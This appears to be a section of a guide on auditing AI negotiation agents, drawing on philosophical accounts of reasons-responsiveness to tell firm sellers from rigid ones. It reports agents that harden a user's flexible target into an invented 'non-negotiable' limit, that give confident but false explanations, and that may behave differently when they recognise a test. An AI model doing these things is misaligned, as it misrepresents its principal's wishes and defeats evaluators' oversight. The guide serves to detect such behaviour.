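The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a similar idea to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) summarises the test as holding fixed the process that produced the action, which they call the mechanism, and seeing whether the person chooses differently when given different reasons. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's responses in such hypothetical cases are evidence that the actual conduct was also a response to reasons. A seller's refusal of $84,000 looks the same whether it results from a lender's minimum or from habit, but what the seller does without the minimum helps to show which.

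Holding the mechanism fixed means using the same model, settings and style of instructions in both versions. If the tester removes the minimum and also adds "think again about whether your price makes sense", the new answer may come from a different process.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out the account's two requirements in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. The first, receptivity, requires that the person be able to recognise good reasons to act differently in a range of cases that form an understandable pattern. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would presumably see that $5 million was too much, and the pattern would make no sense if they could not see the same of $6 million. The second, reactivity, is weaker because it requires only that the person act on a recognised reason in at least one possible case.

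The ticket example is a good reason to test several values. If a seller asks for more when its fallback rises from $60,000 to $70,000 but not when it rises from $70,000 to $80,000, the difference needs explaining.

Todd and Tognazzini also raise a serious objection. Their invented character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he can't see that yours is. Tony responds to reasons in general, so he seems to meet both requirements, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring the one reason he couldn't recognise. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern of recognition is too odd to count, they must also excuse him for slapping other people, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Requiring anyone who recognises one reason of a given type to recognise them all doesn't help either, because Tony could be blind to a whole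 type. The last repair Todd and Tognazzini consider requires the person to be able to recognise the reason actually present.

A tester should adopt that repair. A seller agent might respond to deadlines, rival offers and the buyer's bids, and still ignore what the machine is worth to the seller. Calling that agent "responsive" because it responds to other things would repeat the mistake about Tony. A verdict should therefore name the fact it concerns, as in "rigid towards its fallback".

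Fischer adds that responsiveness to reasons is not enough for responsibility, since someone could implant it by secretly stimulating a person's brain. Where the responsiveness came from matters for blame but not for this audit. Training produced the agent's good dispositions as well as its bad ones, and the tester only needs to know whether the demand changes when the reason for it changes.

### Remove the reason the agent cites

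Suppose the seller refuses $84,000 and cites the lender's minimum of $85,000 from the earlier example. The tester writes a second version of the instructions in which the company has repaid the loan, then replays the talks up to the $84,000 bid. A firm seller with a fallback of $60,000 should now usually accept, while an obstinate one will refuse about as often as before.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for unexpected behaviour in language models. In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 replies. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage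 points, and as making no difference if it moved by 15 or less. A similar gap between the two thresholds is sensible for testing refusals. If the seller's refusal rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, the change lies within that gap, and the lender explains at most part of the seller's behaviour.

The main way to misread the result is to overlook a second reason for the seller to refuse. If another dealer has offered $86,000, the seller should refuse $84,000 with or without the lender. The tester has to remove each reason separately and then both together. The refusal suggests obstinacy only if the seller still refuses when both reasons are gone.

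The agent may also have invented the reason it cites. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied agents bargaining for a simulated user, in 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned its agent against making up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Agents hardened flexible preferences in this way in 17.35 percent of runs where they could consult a user, compared with 2.92 percent where they had only a written description. If the seller has made up its lender, the tester can't check the demand by removing the loan. The tester should instead look for the likely source of the number, such as a target price in the instructions, and change that.

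### Change the facts before the first offer, then after it

An agent can respond to its situation when it chooses an opening price and ignore everything that happens later. To find out, the tester raises the machine's value to the seller from $60,000 to $70,000 before the talks in one version and after the second round in another. Four kinds of seller would behave differently:

| Seller | Value rises before the first offer | Value rises after round 2 |
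|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders its price every round | Asks for more | Asks for more |
| Keeps one price for each buyer | Asks for $85,000 instead of $80,000 | Keeps $80,000, but asks the next buyer for $85,000 |
| Clings to its opening offer | Opens higher | Hardly moves |
| Obstinate | No change | No change |

A seller that clings to its price is a realistic possibility, because final prices in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations closely followed the first price proposed.

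A seller that honours its quoted price is easily mistaken for one that clings to it, because both would keep $80,000 after the change and ask the next buyer for more. The first seller does so because it has a policy of one price per buyer, so the tester removes the reason for that policy. The tester tells the seller that this is the firm's last machine and that no other buyer will ever hear what it sold for. A seller following the policy should then adjust its price during the talks, while a clinging seller still won't.

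If the rules forbid raising an ask, the tester can lower the machine's value instead of raising it. A seller with no price policy should be willing to accept less when the value falls from $70,000 to $60,000.

### Swap roles

A tester can put a seller that appeals to fairness in a position where the same rule costs it money. Suppose the seller refuses $80,000 for a machine because similar machines sell for $90,000, which it calls the fair price. The tester then makes the same agent the buyer, with a limit of $100,000, and a scripted seller asks for $90,000, pointing to the same sales. The agent should pay if it follows the going rate on principle. If it used the rule only because it was profitable, it will refuse, and may argue that an equal split at $80,000 would be fairer.

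An agent can fail this test without being obstinate. If it changes its principle to suit its role, it is responding to its interests, and its demands may track its bargaining position closely. The result shows only that the going rate wasn't the reason for its demands. Some principals would be content with that, since they hired the agent to get a good price, not to be impartial.

Models also bargain differently as buyers and sellers for reasons unrelated to fairness. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90.2 percent as a seller, and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 99.8 percent as a buyer and 96.5 percent as a seller. Cosentino and colleagues' sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while the buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides disagreed about features such as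 the model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. The tester should run the swap once without any talk of fairness, to learn how much the role alone changes the agent's demands.

When a model bargains against itself, the price is evidence of how it bargains in both roles. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, two models that each played both buyer and seller typically gave the buyer the whole surplus, so neither can have been applying an equal-split rule in both roles.

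### Make failure cost more

An agent that holds out for a better price risks losing the sale, and it should stop when the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. Suppose the buyer has bid $80,000, and the seller is told that if it refuses, it has a 75 percent chance of getting $90,000 and otherwise makes no sale. By the rule given earlier for late bids, refusing is better only if the machine is worth more than $50,000 to the seller. A seller interested in money should therefore refuse the bid if the machine is worth $60,000 to it and accept if it is worth $40,000 or less. The tester can set the machine's value to the seller at $60,000, $40,000 and zero, and then add a large penalty for failing to sell.

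A seller that gives in only under the penalty may not have been responsive all along. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred's fear of open spaces is so strong that he hasn't left his house for ten years, but he would leave if it were on fire. Under Fischer and Ravizza's account, Fred is responsive enough to be responsible for staying in, which Mele thinks is wrong. Fischer says he could accept an amendment with "spheres of responsiveness", in which responses to the most extreme reasons wouldn't count, but he concedes that the borders might be hard to draw.

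In the machine sale, the border is easier to find because the calculation puts it at $50,000. A seller that switches from refusing to accepting near that figure is weighing the cost of failure. If the seller instead refuses until failure would bankrupt the firm, it resembles Fred, and the tester should report it as rigid over the range of costs it is likely to face.

This test is unsuitable for a seller under orders not to sell below $85,000, which should refuse $80,000 however much failure costs.

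### Offer another way to meet the stated reason

Suppose the seller insists on $90,000 because dismantling and removing the machine will cost it $10,000, and it wants to keep $80,000. The buyer offers $80,000 and will do that work at its own expense. A firm seller should accept, since it still keeps $80,000, but an obstinate one will go on asking for $90,000, perhaps with a new justification. The union put General Electric in a similar position in 1960 when it proposed moving money within the company's offer at no extra cost.

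A refusal can be reasonable if the package is not really equivalent. The buyer's workers might damage the building, or the agent might be authorised to discuss only the price. Pan and colleagues count it as misbehaviour when an agent proposes or accepts terms outside the scope of the negotiation. One of their agents offered a lower hourly rate in return for follow-on work that was not under negotiation. A careful agent might turn down the free removal for this reason alone. The instructions should therefore state that removal is negotiable and that the buyer is insured.

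The agent may also be bad at comparing packages. Before drawing a conclusion, the tester should copy the conversation and ask the agent in the copy how much the firm would keep under each offer. If it answers $80,000 for both and still refuses, its stated reason doesn't explain the refusal.

### Treat the explanation as a prediction

Karvonen and colleagues treat an agent's explanation of its demand as a claim about what the agent would do in other cases. A fluent explanation alone doesn't prove that the agent has the reason it gives. If a seller says its price is based on the lender's minimum, it should accept $84,000 once the loan is repaid, but still refuse that offer if the loan remains and the machine's value to the seller falls to $40,000. The tester should write down these predictions before running either case.

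*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* describes a way to test whether an agent's explanation helps predict its behaviour. A predictor, which can be another language model, sees the original case and the agent's answer, then guesses what the agent will do in a changed case. It guesses again after seeing the agent's explanation. Suppose it gets 14 of 20 changed cases right without the seller's explanation and 18 with it. The explanation then seems useful, though 20 cases is a small sample. If it gets 18 right both times, the explanation may be true, but it didn't improve the predictions.

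A seller may respond correctly to its fallback but describe its own behaviour badly, so a wrong explanation doesn't make it obstinate. Karvonen and colleagues warn that even the compelling explanations written by their investigating agent were often likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. When they trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

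They also found no sign that a model has special insight into its own workings. Two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies, but each predicted its own replies no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity also did not improve on predictions from the transcript alone. For now, finding out how a model would respond to a changed case still requires running that case.

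### An audit of three sellers

The following three sellers are invented. Each works for a firm that sells many machines to buyers who compare prices. A buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $60,000 to $100,000. As explained earlier, a seller in this position does best to quote each buyer one price. That price is $80,000 when the machine is worth $60,000 to the seller, and it rises or falls by half as much as that value does.

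Seller A says that it asks for $90,000 because that is the going rate. Seller B says that it doesn't concede because other buyers would hear about it and wait for a discount too. Seller C says that it comes down because the buyer is coming up. In the original sale, their asks over four rounds are, in thousands of dollars:

| | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 95, 90, 85, 80 |
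| Total movement, as a share of the bargaining range | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Repeated offers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Anyone who read only these offers would put A and B together as stubborn sellers and call C flexible. The changed scenarios lead to a different grouping:

| Scenario | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine worth 70 to the seller from the start | 90 throughout | 85 throughout | 95, 90, 85, 80 |
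| Value rises from 60 to 70 after round 2 | 90 throughout | 80 throughout, then 85 to the next buyer | 95, 90, 85, 80 |
| Machine worth 85 from the start | 90 throughout | 92.5 throughout | 95, 90, 85, 80 |
| Failure more costly: machine worth only 20 | 90 throughout | 60 throughout | 95, 90, 85, 80 |
| Cited reason removed | 90 throughout | 80, then 70 | 95, 90, 85, 80 |

The last row uses a different change for each seller. A's instructions put the going rate at $75,000 instead of $90,000. C's scripted buyer stops raising its bid. B's buyer truthfully says that $80,000 is beyond its limit, and B then learns that this is the firm's last machine and that B can make one more offer. B offers $70,000, which is the best final offer, as explained earlier.

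B's response slope on its fallback is one half, as predicted, and it abandons its fixed price when the reason for it disappears. A and C have slopes of zero on every fact in the table. With real agents the averages would vary from run to run, so the tester would need the equivalence test described earlier before calling A or C rigid. C does change its offers, but not in response to its situation or the buyer's behaviour. When the machine is worth $85,000 to C, C still lowers its price to $80,000 and will sell at a $5,000 loss.

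The other tests give the same result. When A is made the buyer and asked to pay the going rate of $90,000, it refuses, so it doesn't follow the going rate on principle, though it claimed to. Swapping B's role would show little, because B has made no claim about fairness. A also turns down $80,000 in cash plus a used machine that a dealer has agreed to buy for $10,000, a package worth $90,000. If the delay costs it nothing, B accepts $74,000 now and a bank-guaranteed $6,000 in three months, because the price is still $80,000. The explanations A and C gave don't predict what they did. By those explanations, A should have lowered its price with the going rate, and C should have stopped when the buyer did.

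Profits would be a poor guide to the same question. If buyers accept the first price they can afford, C earns an average of $13,750 per negotiation in the original sale, while B earns only $10,000. Once patient buyers learn to wait for C's last offer, C also earns $10,000. When buyers wait in this way and the machine is worth $70,000, C earns only $625 less than B, as calculated earlier, and that difference could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

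B is therefore firm, and A and C are rigid. Before calling A obstinate, the tester should also check whether it was instructed to charge $90,000. Only comparing A and C with their earlier versions can show whether training made them rigid.

### Hard cases

Some commitments are useful only because they can't be undone. Suppose the seller has locked its price at $90,000 in a sales system that nobody can change until the talks end. Changing the facts after that won't distinguish a firm seller from an obstinate one, since both will ask for $90,000. The tester has to vary the buyer's limit before the price is locked. If the seller knows that limit and can commit first, the price it locks in should rise with the limit. If it locks in $90,000 whatever the limit is, the commitment is itself a habit. If training instilled the commitment, there may be no earlier moment to test, and the tester then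 can't tell whether the seller is firm or obstinate.

When the principal has fixed the price, the right test varies the principal's instruction. The tester runs three versions, with a strict minimum of $85,000, a flexible target of $85,000, and no figure. If the fallback is $60,000, a faithful agent refuses $84,000 in the first version and usually accepts it in the other two. An agent that refuses just as often with the flexible target is treating the target as a limit. The tester should record what the agent accepts as well as what it tells the buyer. In Pan and colleagues' games, hardening had almost no relation to the agent's payoff, which suggests that agents often harden what they say without changing what they accept.

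The principal may also enforce the minimum with software that blocks any lower price. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a similar case in which Frank Zappa chooses to play the banjo while a demon, Jerry Garcia, stands ready to make him play it if he hesitates. Zappa can't do otherwise, but he may still be playing for his own reasons. To find out, we can imagine the demon gone and ask whether Zappa would play the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. Similarly, the tester can switch off the block in a simulated sale to see how the agent responds without it.

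The principal's involvement can change the agent's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents with a user to consult made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, and they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. The user's presence may not fully explain the difference, because these agents had to ask for the preferences that the others received in writing. Still, if an agent will report to a manager during real talks, the audit should include a manager or a good simulation of one.

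A habit that suits the situation is harder to spot because it does no damage. Aristotle distinguished people who hold to an opinion because it is right from people who would hold to any opinion and so hold to the right one only "accidentally". A seller that always asks for $80,000 is accidentally right in the original machine sale. Zhang and colleagues' models, which kept the same bargaining style against every type of opponent, might also be accidentally right. The tester needs at least one scenario in which the right price differs from the agent's usual one. If the agent will only ever work where $80,000 is the right price, its rigidity is harmless, but the audit should still report it in case conditions change.

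The hardest agent to assess is one that recognises the test. It might adjust its demand to its fallback during an audit, because the instructions look like an experiment, and then go back to demanding $95,000 at work. Karvonen and colleagues point out that no clean experiment can establish whether an unspoken awareness of being tested caused a model's behaviour. They also failed to get useful predictions from tools that read a model's internal activity, which is discouraging because testers would most want such tools in cases like this.

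A tester can compare an obvious test with one disguised as an ordinary sale. If the response slope is 0.5 in the obvious test and 0.05 in the disguised one, the lower figure better indicates how the agent negotiates in real work. If both are 0.5, the result is encouraging, but the agent may have recognized the disguised sale as a test.

A firm can go further by experimenting in real negotiations. It might, for instance, randomly give the agent a minimum price of $83,000 for some machines and $87,000 for otherwise identical ones. Since the sales are real, the agent can't correctly conclude that nothing depends on them. The experiment costs the firm a little money and tests only how the agent responds to its instructions.

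### When the verdict should be "undetermined"

A tester should call an agent firm only if removing the reason for its demand moves the demand in the predicted direction by more than a trivial amount. Calling an agent rigid requires more evidence. The tester must show that the agent knew the reason was gone, that no other reason supported the demand, that the rules allowed the demand to move, and that the data rule out a response large enough to matter.

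"Undetermined" is the right verdict in several common situations:

| What the tester found | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The predicted change is zero or close to it | A larger change, or a different fact |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and the predicted response | More runs |
| The agent can't state the new fact when asked in a copy of the talks | Clearer instructions, then a repeat |
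| The demand has two supporting reasons, and the tester removed only one | A version without either |
| The agent had already made a binding commitment | A version that starts before the commitment |
| The agent responds in obvious tests, and there are no disguised ones | A disguised test or random variation in real sales |

An agent can also get different verdicts for different facts about its situation. The same seller might be firm when its fallback changes, rigid when a deadline approaches, and undetermined on rival offers because nobody has tested it with one. Averaging these verdicts into a single score would hide the most useful information, namely which facts the agent ignores. A company whose agent ignores deadlines could still use it for sales that have none, and have a person take over when time is short.
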